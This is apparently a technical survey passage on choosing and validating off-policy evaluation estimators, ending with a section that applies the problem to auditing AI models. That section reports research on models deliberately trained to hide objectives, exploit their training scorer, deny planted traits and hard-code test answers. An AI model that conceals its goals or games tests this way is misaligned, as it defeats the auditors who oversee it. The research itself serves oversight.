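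Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, adapt the test to the target policy. Their selector, PAS-IF, works as follows:

1. Train a neural network that gives each record a probability of going into part 1 of the log, based on the case and the action. All other records go into part 2.
2. Split the log at random using these probabilities. Because the probabilities depend on the action, the two parts look as if different policies had produced them.
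3. Average the rewards in part 1. This estimates the value of the policy that part 1 imitates.
4. Use each candidate to estimate the same value from part 2, and square the difference.
5. Repeat this on ten resampled copies of the log, and pick the candidate with the lowest average.

The network learns to make the importance ratios between the two parts resemble those between the target and behavior policies, while keeping part 1 at about 20% of the log. Suppose a log has 1,000 records and two equally common actions, and the target policy takes the first action 80% of the time. The true ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. With 200 records in part 1, the closest match uses about 146 with the first action and 54 with the second, which gives ratios of 1.65 and 0.48. The match can't be exact because moving records into part 1 also changes part 2.

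PAS-IF assumes that an estimator's error on this imitation problem is a good guide to its error on the real one. Udagawa and colleagues tested this on 40,985 records from an online shop that had used three policies to assign coupons. They treated each policy in turn as the target and withheld its data from the selection methods. The table compares PAS-IF with the simpler method of treating one of the remaining policies as the target. A relative regret of 1 means the chosen estimator's mean squared error was twice the best estimator's.

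| Target policy | Relative regret: PAS-IF | Simpler method | Rank correlation: PAS-IF | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.76 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.83 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 3.58 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

PAS-IF did better each time, but the results varied a lot over the ten runs, and its ranking of the estimators was barely correlated with their true ranking. Its advantage was clearer in simulations with 21 candidate estimators, especially when the target policy was very different from both behavior policies. In those simulations, the policy selected using PAS-IF was on average 0.8% worse than the best of 20 policies, compared with 3.4% for the simpler method.

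The imitation is poor when the actions the target policy takes most often are very rare in the log. In the shop example, a log of 1,000 visitors includes about ten who saw the new product. Even if all ten go into part 1, they make up only 5% of it, while the target policy shows the product to everyone.

Two later studies found that PAS-IF did poorly in their tests. Cief and colleagues found that it tended to select the reward model even when that model was inaccurate, and they suspect that the split gives a biased estimate of the truth. They also had to change the network because training was numerically unstable on some datasets.

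#### Cross-validation with an unbiased estimator

Cief and colleagues choose among estimators with off-policy cross-validation (OCV), which splits the log at random ten times. For each split, OCV runs a candidate on one part and an unbiased estimator, called the validator, on the other, then squares the difference between the two estimates. The validator can be importance sampling or a doubly robust estimator. Su and colleagues had argued that cross-validation fails in OPE because there is no unbiased, low-variance way to compare estimators. Cief and colleagues point out that a single label in supervised learning is also a noisy sample, and that cross-validation works there because it averages over many labels.

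OCV divides the records between the candidate estimator and the validator in proportion to their variances, so a validator with nine times the candidate's variance gets 90% of the data. The usual practice is the reverse, with 90% for training and 10% for validation. In Cief and colleagues' tests, splitting by variance made the selector much more accurate.

The comparison with supervised learning is only partly convincing. A held-out set of 10,000 patients provides 10,000 separate checks of a classifier, whereas a held-out log gives OCV one estimate of one number. Repeating the split averages out the luck of the split, but not the luck of the log. Cief and colleagues' error bound includes the term

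4(μ̃ − J(π))²

where μ̃ is the validator's average over all possible splits. For importance sampling, this average is simply the estimate from the whole log. With many splits, a candidate's score is therefore roughly its squared distance from that estimate, plus a penalty for noise.

Because of the noise penalty, OCV doesn't always choose the estimator it uses as the validator. On glass, a small dataset, the doubly robust estimator was inaccurate, but OCV still chose well with it as the validator.

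For their main experiments, Cief and colleagues converted nine classification datasets into one-step decision problems. The action is a guess at the label, and the reward is 1 if the guess is right. The true policy value is easy to calculate because the dataset contains every label. They used OCV to tune seven estimators under 90 combinations of dataset, target policy and behavior policy. Where an estimator's inventors had supplied a formula for its setting, the formula generally did best, but OCV often matched it and usually beat SLOPE and PAS-IF. When OCV and PAS-IF were used to choose both the estimator and its settings, OCV's mean squared error was about a tenth of PAS-IF's. SLOPE could not be used in that test because the candidates had no clear order.

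OCV replaces the ground truth with the validator, so it fails when the validator is biased. When Cief and colleagues used the reward model as the validator, OCV systematically chose the reward model, even though it was inaccurate.

An unbiased validator can also be too noisy. If the shop's log has only 100 visitors, there is a 74% chance that none of them saw and bought the new product. Importance sampling then estimates the policy value as 0, and OCV ranks the candidates whose estimates are closest to 0 highest. This would be normal in problems with many steps, and Cief and colleagues leave the extension to such problems for future work.

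### Weighting the estimators instead of picking one

An analyst doesn't have to discard all but one estimate. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *OPERA*, combine several estimates into a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. If estimator i has weight αᵢ, the mean squared error of the combination is

Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ E[(v̂ᵢ − J(π))(v̂ⱼ − J(π))]

If two estimators have unrelated errors and mean squared errors of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combination has a mean squared error of 0.8. Weights can also be negative. If one estimator is always 1 too high and another is always 2 too high, weights of 2 and −1 cancel the bias. With the best weights, the combination is at least as accurate as the best single estimator, because the weights could always give that estimator a weight of 1 and the others 0.

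Finding these weights also requires J(π). OPERA replaces it using the bootstrap, a standard way to measure sampling error. It samples many smaller logs from the original with replacement and runs every estimator on each. It measures each estimator's error as the distance between its estimates on these smaller logs and its estimate on the full log.

OPERA compares each estimator's bootstrap estimates with that estimator's original estimate, which can reveal instability but not a bias that persists across resamples. An estimator that always returns 7 has a bootstrapped error of zero, so OPERA would give it all the weight.

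Nie and colleagues' measurements show that the gap can be large. They used 200 logged episodes from a simulator of sepsis treatment, with the full patient state available in one version and part of it hidden in the other.

| | True mean squared error | Bootstrapped estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Full state: importance sampling | 0.3445 | 0.0056 |
| Full state: FQE | 0.0077 | 0.0011 |
| Hidden state: importance sampling | 0.0161 | 0.0088 |
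| Hidden state: FQE | 0.0979 | 0.0163 |

All four estimates are too low, one by a factor of about 60. The order of the two estimators is still right in both versions, which may be enough to produce useful weights.

Nie and colleagues prove that the bootstrapped errors become accurate in large logs when every estimator is compared with one known to approach the true policy value, instead of with itself. They also tried this in practice, with importance sampling as the reference. It improved the final estimate in two of four sepsis tests and worsened it in the other two, probably because importance sampling adds its own noise.

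OPERA was more accurate than every estimator it combined in all four of those tests, though usually by a small margin. It did better on longer robot-movement tasks, where it combined four FQE estimates from two settings and two stopping times. The table shows the root mean squared error of the estimated policy value. "Most stable" means picking the single estimate with the lowest bootstrapped error.

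| Dataset | OPERA | Most stable | Plain average | BVFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 13.0 | 15.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 8.5 | 12.5 | 120.8 | 16.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 46.0 | 65.0 | 218.6 | 140.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 100.5 | 111.8 | 262.1 | 166.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 138.3 | 167.4 | 187.2 | 221.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 149.0 | 183.8 | 859.4 | 264.1 |

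Choosing the most stable estimate beat BVFT on all six datasets, even though stability doesn't directly measure bias. This is probably because FQE runs that are close to diverging are both unstable and very inaccurate. An analyst can't rely on stability when the candidates include a simple model that is stable but wrong.

When the log was very small, OPERA also did worse than selectors that pick a single estimator, because it has no step for discarding a bad estimator.

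### Learning the choice from synthetic problems

In *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning*, Felicioni, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2024) generated 250,000 synthetic one-step problems, for which they could compute every estimator's true error. They used these problems to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict an estimator's mean squared error from 43 features. The features include the number of records, the variance of the rewards, several measures of how much the target and behavior policies differ, and properties of the estimator itself. For a new log, their selector, AutoOPE, computes the features and picks the estimator with the lowest predicted error.

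The idea is plausible because theory already connects some of these features to error. For instance, the error bound for importance sampling grows with a measure of the difference between the two policies and shrinks with the number of records.

Felicioni and colleagues compared AutoOPE with PAS-IF on data from a fashion retailer that had shown some products completely at random. The target policy was another policy the retailer had used, so its value was known. AutoOPE's relative regret was 0.79, compared with 4.54 for PAS-IF, and its rank correlation with the true order of the estimators was 0.69, compared with 0.08. AutoOPE also had lower regret on 37 of 40 problems made from eight classification datasets. It was about ten times faster because it needs no training on the new log.

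AutoOPE assumes that the features determine the error and that real problems resemble the synthetic ones. When real problems differ from the synthetic ones, Felicioni and colleagues' error bound gains a term that grows with the chi-squared divergence between their distributions. This divergence is infinite if real problems can have features that never occur in the synthetic set. An analyst can't calculate it because the distribution of real problems is unknown.

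The features can also be identical when the errors are not, as in the earlier example of two worlds with the same log.

The published tests barely test this weakness because every action appeared often in their data. The fashion data came from completely random choices, and in the classification problems the behavior policy chose at random 80% of the time. Felicioni and colleagues did not compare AutoOPE with SLOPE or OCV. AutoOPE is limited to one-step problems, and extending it to longer ones would require a way to generate realistic synthetic environments.

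### Selection creates a bias of its own

When an analyst picks the option with the best score, that score is biased in the option's favor, even if each score is unbiased on its own. For example, suppose an analyst is choosing among 100 policies that each have a true value of 0.5, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 is about 0.75 on average. With 1,000 policies, it is about 0.82. An analyst who reports the highest estimate as that policy's value will therefore tend to overstate it, because picking the highest estimate favors policies whose noise happened to be positive.

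Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, state this as two inequalities. If V̂ is an unbiased estimate of the value V, θ\* is the best setting and θ̂ is the setting with the highest estimate, then

E[V̂(θ̂)] ≥ V(θ\*) ≥ E[V(θ̂)]

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for θ\*, which is right on average. The second holds because no setting has a higher true value than θ\*. On average, the setting with the highest estimate is therefore estimated to be better than the true value of θ\*, while its own true value is no higher than that and usually lower.

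Selecting the policy with the highest estimate can also replace the current policy with a worse one. Suppose the shop's current policy is added to the 100 and has a true value of 0.6, which the shop knows almost exactly from running it. The current policy is the best of the 101, but it will almost certainly not be selected, because at least one of the others will have an estimate above 0.6.

Saito and Nomura observed both effects in a simulation with ten actions, 1,000 training records and 1,000 validation records. A search program learned policies using 1,000 combinations of settings. From these policies and the behavior policy, it kept the one with the highest importance-sampling estimate on the validation records. They repeated the search 25 times for each of three behavior policies.

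The estimated value rose steadily during the search in all three cases. With a moderately good behavior policy, the true value hardly changed. With a very good behavior policy, the search ended with a policy significantly worse than the one it started from, but an analyst with only the log would have seen a large estimated improvement.

A better search program made this worse. TPE, the search program in the main experiment, uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. It found higher estimates than random search did, but with the very good behavior policy, random search ended with a better true value because TPE had moved toward settings whose values were greatly overestimated. Saito and Nomura show that the shortfall in true value equals the shortfall in estimated value plus a term that grows with how much the selected settings are overestimated. Improving the search reduces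 the shortfall in estimated value but can increase the overestimation term.

One proposed correction replaces the plain estimate with a more conservative one, and a second favors policies that imitate the behavior policy. The corrections reportedly help most where an ordinary search would choose a policy worse than the behavior policy.

A simple conservative rule, subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate, shows why this can work. In the example with 101 policies, the current policy keeps its score of almost 0.6, while each of the others loses 0.2. One of the others then scores highest only about 13% of the time. However, the rule will sometimes reject a better policy because there is little data on it.

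The estimator with the lowest estimated error tends to be one whose error is underestimated, so an analyst shouldn't report that figure as the accuracy of the final answer. Selection doesn't specifically favor high policy values, though, because the criterion is low estimated error. OCV compares all candidates with the same validator, so candidates that err in the same direction as the validator look best. For example, if the validator's estimate is 0.1 too high on a particular log, OCV favors candidates that are also too high.

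To guard against lucky scores, OCV adds a margin to each candidate's average score based on how much that score varies between splits. With an ordinary 90/10 split, the margin greatly reduced the error of the selected estimates. When Cief and colleagues instead divided the data according to the variances, the margin made no further difference, which suggests that much of the error had come from giving a noisy validator too little data.

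For policy selection, an analyst can also hold out a third part of the log from both training and selection, and estimate only the selected policy's value on it. The noise in this part is independent of the choice, so an unbiased estimator stays unbiased. This corrects the reported value, but it can't improve the choice and leaves less data for making it.

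## Testing selectors where the true value is known

Researchers judge a selector by testing it on problems where they can determine the true policy value. Most use a simulator, where they run a behavior policy to produce a log, then run the target policy many times and average its total discounted reward per run. The selector receives only the log and the candidates, and the researchers compare the estimate it picks with that average.

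The average is an estimate too, but researchers can make it as precise as they like by running more episodes. Voloshin and colleagues ran each target policy for 10,000 episodes, which makes the standard error 1% of the standard deviation of a single episode's return. Paine and colleagues ran 100 episodes per policy, which makes it 10%.

Other tests use real data, such as fully labeled classification datasets or the logs of a shop that ran several policies. These tests avoid a simulator's simplifications, but most involve only one decision per case.

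### Three measures of success

Researchers usually report three measures, which *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) lists as the standard ones:

- **Absolute error** is the distance between the estimated and true policy values, averaged over the target policies.
- **Rank correlation** (Spearman's) compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
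- **Regret@k** is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the best policy among the k with the highest estimates. It describes an analyst who can afford to try k policies for real and keep the best.

In the following example, two selectors each choose an estimate for four policies.

| | True value | Selector 1's estimate | Selector 2's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 60 | 14 |
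| Policy 2 | 20 | 70 | 17 |
| Policy 3 | 30 | 80 | 37 |
| Policy 4 | 40 | 90 | 35 |
| Average absolute error | | 50 | 4.75 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0.8 |
| Regret@1 | | 0 | 10 |
| Regret@2 | | 0 | 0 |

Selector 1 ranks the policies perfectly, although every estimate is 50 too high. An analyst who only wants to deploy the best policy should prefer it, but it would badly mislead a hospital that wants to know whether policy 4 is better than its current practice, which has a value of 60. Estimator selection should therefore be judged by absolute error, and a high rank correlation is weak evidence that a selector is good.

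Published figures are hard to compare because papers scale them differently. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst policies, which turns selector 2's regret of 10 into 0.33. Paine and colleagues divide by the value of the best policy, which gives 0.25.

Dividing by the policy value can also make a large error look small. In a test on records of 11,400 pairs of twins, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* reports that importance sampling had a typical error of 1.6% of the policy value. But the policies hardly differed in value, so the same error was 62% of the achievable range.

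None of the three measures separates the selector's mistakes from the candidates' own errors. If the best candidate is off by 9 and the selector's choice is off by 10, the selector did nearly as well as possible. A fair test therefore also includes the errors of the best candidate and of a randomly chosen candidate.

### Benchmarks from 2019 to 2021

The early benchmarks compared estimators rather than selectors. Voloshin and colleagues hoped to replace selection with advice about which estimator suits which conditions. The last column of the table shows how often each recommended estimator came within 10% of the best one across all the conditions they tested.

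| Conditions | Recommended estimator | Near the best |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions, very different policies | FQE | 23.7% |
| Long episodes, similar policies, a good kernel | An occupancy-ratio method | 19.0% |
| Short episodes, similar policies | A normalized form of importance sampling | 4.7% |
| A model class that fits the problem badly | MAGIC with FQE | 30.0% |

Some of their results contradicted common beliefs. In one comparison, a larger difference between the policies made the estimates about 100 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in episode length, which many researchers thought was the main cause of large errors, made them about 10 times less accurate. Doubly robust estimators also didn't always beat simpler ones. On the Atari game Enduro, no method that fit a value function or a model was convincingly better than averaging the behavior policy's own rewards.

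Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the advice is hard to follow. An analyst may not know how badly a model class fits, how random the environment is or whether the log is large enough. The researchers called a systematic technique for choosing among estimators "an important missing piece".

In 2020, Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies per task, using three algorithms with various settings, and ranked the policies by FQE's estimates. The high rank correlations came from the two algorithms that keep a policy close to the behavior policy. Regret@5 was also low for those algorithms, and often close to zero.

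The third algorithm, D4PG, has no such restraint. On simulated humanoid tasks, its policies looked the best according to the values it learned during training, but they were actually the worst. FQE overestimated them less, though still considerably, and ranked the policies poorly. FQE would have looked much better on a benchmark containing only the first two algorithms.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), by Fu and colleagues, introduced DeepOPE to give researchers a common set of difficult problems with large logs and long episodes. DeepOPE reuses environments and logs from two collections, D4RL and RL Unplugged, and adds target policies, including snapshots from different stages of training. Some of the logs come from human demonstrations or random exploration, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes.

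DeepOPE is still in use. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses DeepOPE's measures and compares a new simulator with five of the benchmark's original estimators. DeepOPE's problems remain hard, since the tournaments' choices on its MuJoCo tasks were off by about 60% of the range of policy values.

When a benchmark supplies the true values, researchers can also use them to choose settings. *HOPE* (2023) ran FQE with four stopping thresholds and reported the one with the lowest average error. It ran another estimator, DualDICE, with three random seeds and again reported the best. This favors the competing methods, but analysts couldn't do it in practice because they don't know the true values.

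The effect can be large. If a single estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, its average absolute error is about 0.8. Picking the most accurate of three independent estimates like this reduces the average error to about 0.33, even though the method is no better.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Saito, Udagawa and colleagues, 2021) addresses how an estimator's error depends on its settings. Suppose one estimator has an error of 1 with its best setting and 10 with most others, while a second has an error of 3 with every setting. The first ranks higher in a table of best results. An analyst who can't tell which setting is best should choose the second, since its robustness to settings reduces the need for a selector.

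### Candidates made by altering a simulator

Testing a selector requires candidates as well as true values. In most earlier tests, researchers trained the candidates with FQE, which gave them little control over the candidates' quality or variety. Liu and colleagues also found that FQE often diverged for policies from one popular training algorithm. Their 2025 protocol therefore creates candidates by altering the simulator, without any training.

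The protocol works as follows:

1. Create a row of simulators that differ in one respect. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, Liu and colleagues used 15 strengths of gravity from 9 to 51, or 15 noise levels from 10 to 100. The noise is a random force on the robot at every step.
2. Declare one of the simulators to be the real environment, and log 3,200 transitions from it.
3. For each candidate simulator and target policy, compute the Q-values that the selectors need.
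4. Let each selector choose a candidate for each target policy, and average the errors in the policy value.

The third step is possible because the selectors use a Q-function only at the logged states and actions and at the step after each, so each candidate needs just 6,400 values per target policy. Liu and colleagues computed each value by starting the candidate simulator from the relevant state, running 128 episodes of up to 1,024 steps and averaging the discounted rewards. With 15 candidates and ten target policies, this required about 123 million episodes per log. They saved the results, so testing another selector or a subset of the candidates takes very little computation.

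They also checked that the policy values differed between simulators, because even a random choice would look accurate if the values were nearly identical. To measure uncertainty, they resampled each log instead of collecting new ones, since a new log would have required new Q-values.

#### Gaps, missing truth and coverage

Because researchers control the candidates, they can vary one difficulty at a time. For example, in the test with one neighbor on each side of the true environment, the true noise level was 55, and the neighbors' noise levels moved outward from about 49 and 61 to 10 and 100. Errors were largest at intermediate distances.

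Suppose a selector must choose between two candidates, one of them correct, whose policy values differ by d. It compares their scores, which differ by d plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Difference d | Chance of choosing wrongly | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

When the candidates are very different, choosing the wrong one would matter a lot, but selectors almost never make that mistake. A benchmark can therefore make selectors look good just by using candidates that are very similar or very different.

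Another test removed the real environment from the list of candidates. The real environment's noise level was 10. The five candidates' noise levels ranged from 10 to 36 at first and from 74 to 100 at the end. All the selectors' errors grew in a similar way, but this is hard to interpret because even a perfect selector's error would grow as the best available candidate got worse.

For the coverage test, Liu and colleagues needed logged data with little information about the target policies, so they collected it from new behavior policies trained with a different network and under stronger gravity than any candidate. Most selectors did worse as the share of this data increased.

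#### How these candidates may help a selector

In the main tests, one candidate was exactly right. Most tournament guarantees require this condition, but it rarely holds in practice. Having an exactly right candidate can also change which selector performs best. For instance, the penalty in pairwise Bellman validation matters mainly when every candidate is somewhat wrong.

The wrong candidates may also be unrealistically well behaved. Each is the correct Q-function of some environment, so its values are consistent with one another apart from rollout noise, even at states missing from the log. An FQE run can produce values that fit no possible environment. A Q-function trained by residual minimization can satisfy the Bellman equation on the log even when its values are badly wrong, and altering Hopper would produce such a candidate only by accident.

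The candidates also differ in only one setting, either gravity or noise level. The difference between two of them is therefore likely to resemble the error of either one, which helps selectors that use candidates or their differences as critics. FQE runs may be wrong in unrelated ways. They may also share a mistake because, unlike the altered simulators, they all learned from the same log.

How much this help matters is uncertain. The differences between tournaments on Hopper nearly vanished on DeepOPE, where the candidates came from FQE. But the tasks and logs changed too. A more informative test would change only the candidates.

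### Can the log show when to trust an estimate?

In August 2026, Binshuang Li released a benchmark for a simpler problem, in which an organization scores people and treats those with the highest scores. For example, a company might send an offer to the 20% of customers most likely to respond. Li tested six estimators on five datasets and asked whether an analyst could tell from the log alone when an estimate was unreliable.

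Li kept the target policy fixed and varied the behavior policy. When behavior policies were least random, importance sampling was off by more than 10% in 8% of cases if the behavior policy used the same scores as the target policy, and in 32% of cases if the behavior policy was unrelated to the target policy.

A low effective sample size was a useful warning sign of large errors. When we compared a case with a large error to one without, the case with the large error had the lower effective sample size about 85% of the time, and 83% of the time on a new set of simulated outcomes. A warning rule with a fixed threshold flagged 21% of the new cases. Just over half of the flagged cases had large errors, compared with 7% of the rest.

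The threshold did not carry over to another set of tests, because the logs were much larger and no case had an error above 10%. Effective sample size was also little help in comparing several target policies on one log, which is what an analyst usually needs to do. Within single logs, its median correlation with error was only −0.11.

These results assume that the analyst knows the behavior policy's probabilities. When Li estimated them instead, importance sampling failed in 37% to 63% of cases, up from 6%, while doubly robust estimates barely changed. With the crudest estimate, which gave everyone the same probability of treatment, a low effective sample size was no longer a warning sign, because cases with large errors tended to have the higher effective sample size.

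#### When the reference is also an estimate

Three of Li's datasets come from randomized trials, where the true value of a new policy is not known exactly, so Li used an unbiased estimate as the reference. The ranking of estimators depended on whose data the reference used. An importance-weighted or doubly robust method was best on all three datasets when the reference used the same people as the estimators, but a plain outcome model, which predicts each person's result, was best on all three when it used different people.

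The likely reason is that the reference and the estimate share noise. The reference is a form of importance sampling, so an importance-sampling estimate from the same people tends to be too high or too low when the reference is. Benchmarks on real logs should therefore calculate the reference from separate records. Even then, noise in the reference can hide the differences between estimators. Using separate records increased every estimator's measured error by 48% to 114%, much more than the estimators differed from one another.

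Design choices can also decide whether a setting appears to matter. In the main tests, Li kept every action's probability at or above 2%, which limits importance weights to 50. With this limit, tuning Switch-DR's threshold made no difference in 97% of cases. In a separate test with a minimum probability of 0.5%, clipping the weights reduced importance sampling's median error from 0.111 to 0.090.

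The twins data allowed a check against recorded rather than simulated outcomes, because one twin's result can stand in for what would have happened to the other. Outcome models again outperformed importance sampling, and the other main patterns also reappeared, but the numerical thresholds did not transfer.

### What researchers report without a true value

In the sepsis study by Pei and colleagues, from November 2026, the true policy value is unknown. A language model trained on clinicians' decisions proposes eight treatments, and a separate Q-function chooses among them. Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, so with discounting every policy value must lie between −1 and 1.

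| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model with selection | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Conventional value-based policy | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 |

The main result is an estimated improvement of 0.214 over clinicians, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. FQE also gives an improvement, but a smaller one of 0.118. For the conventional policy, one of the FQE and doubly robust estimates is better than the clinicians and the other is worse, though the doubly robust estimate is very uncertain. For random treatment, the doubly robust estimate is below the lowest possible value.

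Pei and colleagues selected the FQE models by their TD loss on validation patients. They had few alternatives with only the log, but such losses were unreliable guides to accuracy in the MuJoCo experiments. The doubly robust estimate also has settings, including a limit on the importance ratios that affected nearly half of the ratios for the main policy. The 95% interval treats the fitted models as fixed, so it omits the uncertainty from choosing and training them.

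In place of a true value, the study reports agreement between two estimators, confidence intervals, measures of overlap and results from a second hospital. At that hospital, the estimated improvement was 0.058 and its confidence interval included zero. Pei and colleagues conclude that their figures are estimates under a particular protocol and do not establish an effect on mortality. They are right, because the estimators disagree elsewhere in the table by more than this improvement.

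Earlier benchmarks don't settle which column to trust. Voloshin and colleagues found that FQE and similar methods do better when the policies differ a lot, the log is small and the behavior policy has to be estimated. All three conditions hold here. But they also found that doubly robust methods do better when the state omits important information, and a patient's record almost certainly does. These findings favor different estimators, and we can't tell from the log whether the missing information matters more than the other three conditions.

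### Does a benchmark only move the regress?

A benchmark scores selectors against true values instead of another estimate, but only on the benchmark's own problems. An analyst who picks a selector for sepsis treatment because it did best on Hopper is assuming that the two problems are alike in the ways that matter. The regress described earlier therefore continues, because the choice of benchmark is another setting that the analyst can't validate with the hospital's log.

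The choice of benchmark matters in practice because selectors' rankings often change from one benchmark to another. IBES did well on small control problems but not on Atari games, and PAS-IF did well in its inventors' tests but not in two later studies. An analyst could find a published test that supports almost any recent selector.

Matching the benchmark to the real problem helps only partly. An analyst can compare the two on episode length, log size and how much the policies differ, but can't tell from the real problem's log how accurate the best candidate estimator is or what happens in states the log omits. Both can determine which selector works.

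A benchmark can still rule out bad selectors. If a selector fails with plenty of data, good coverage and the correct answer among its candidates, there is little reason to trust it without those advantages. Success under these conditions is much weaker evidence that a selector is good, because the advantages may explain the result.

The case for ruling out a selector is strongest when we know why it failed. Squared TD error did badly on noisy versions of Hopper, as expected from the double-sampling problem, which arises in any environment with random transitions. The same problem applies to hospital data if similar patients respond differently to the same treatment. In Li's results, too, the causes of failure carried over to new data, but the numerical thresholds did not.

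A failure should count against a selector only if its cause is also present in the new problem. For example, squared TD error's failure in noisy tests would be a poor reason to reject it for a nearly deterministic machine. Eliminating selectors this way usually leaves several to choose from, as it did with the four tournaments on DeepOPE.

An analyst can also adapt Liu and colleagues' protocol to their own problem by building several simulators consistent with the real log, treating each in turn as the truth, and generating a new log of the same size from it. A selector that often fails these tests is a poor choice for the real data. These tests are more relevant than tests on Hopper, though the result still depends on at least one simulator resembling reality.

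Such a test can also show that the log is inadequate. If two of the simulators produce the same log but different policy values, as in the two-worlds example, no selector can do well in both.

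## Validating methods that predict untested AI behavior

Before releasing an AI model, a company can watch how it behaves in tests. What the company needs to know is how the model will behave afterwards, in far more conversations and in situations that nobody tested. Audits, test suites and statistical forecasts all try to estimate this, and their accuracy is as hard to check as that of an OPE estimator. The two problems correspond as follows:

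| Off-policy evaluation | Evaluation of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Target policy | The AI system |
| Log | Its observed behavior in tests |
| Unknown policy value | Its conduct in untested conditions, such as how often it deceives users |
| Estimator | An audit, a test suite or a forecast |
| The estimator's settings | The choice of prompts, the number of attempts, the grader |

AI test data usually comes from the same system under different conditions, whereas the log in off-policy evaluation comes from a different policy. Both have a similar problem: the recorded situations either aren't the ones that matter or appear in the wrong proportions. Two AI systems could also behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, just as two environments could produce the same log but give the policy being evaluated different values.

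When the true answer is unknown, researchers have used three substitutes for it. They train models to have a known flaw and see whether auditors find it, compare forecasts with what happens later, and check whether separate evaluators agree.

### Models with planted traits

Liu and colleagues knew the true policy values in their tests because they built the environments themselves. AI researchers can do something similar by training a "model organism", a model deliberately given a particular trait, and then asking auditors to find the trait. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for this approach: the truth about naturally occurring misbehavior is often unknown.

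In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

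AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 traits, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained four models to have each trait. They instilled it with either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the model not to admit to it with either a weaker or a stronger method.

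The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and then submitted ten guesses about its trait. A separate AI classifier counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
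| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A version of the model steered toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the trait and how strongly they had trained the model against admitting it. Text completion with a second model succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned the trait from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the investigator less successful. A company that tested its auditing tools only on the easier models would badly overestimate how well they work on the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that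 nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models, so the choice of training method is another setting that can't be validated.

They also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool pointed to internal features related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Lambert and colleagues observed a similar mismatch in learned simulators. A tool therefore needs testing as part of a complete audit, which takes much more work than checking its output alone.

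The scoring rule is also generous. In a real audit, nobody could tell the investigator which of its ten guesses was right, and a company might spend a long time checking the other nine. However, a guess that counts as wrong may describe a real flaw, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks already in the original model. The benchmark measures how often auditors find the planted trait, but it gives little information about how often they raise false alarms.

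#### Do planted traits resemble natural ones?

Knowing the truth about a planted trait is useful only if auditors find natural traits about as easily as planted ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They built 61 small models with three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of a reference model.

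Tools that inspect a model's internal activity revealed the trait much more clearly in some models than in others. One method of planting the trait mixed it into the model's original training data, which is probably closer to how a natural trait would develop. The trait was often harder to detect in these models than in models trained on it separately afterwards. It was usually much harder still to detect in models trained to imitate another model that had the trait. Few other patterns held across traits, tools and types of model. These results suggest that many planted traits are unrealistically easy to find.

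Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a bias in the other direction: planting a trait can damage the rest of the model, which can make the trait harder to read. They took 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for answering yes or no, and trained new versions with the same rules by a different method. The published models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. The new versions regained much of what was lost on both scores.

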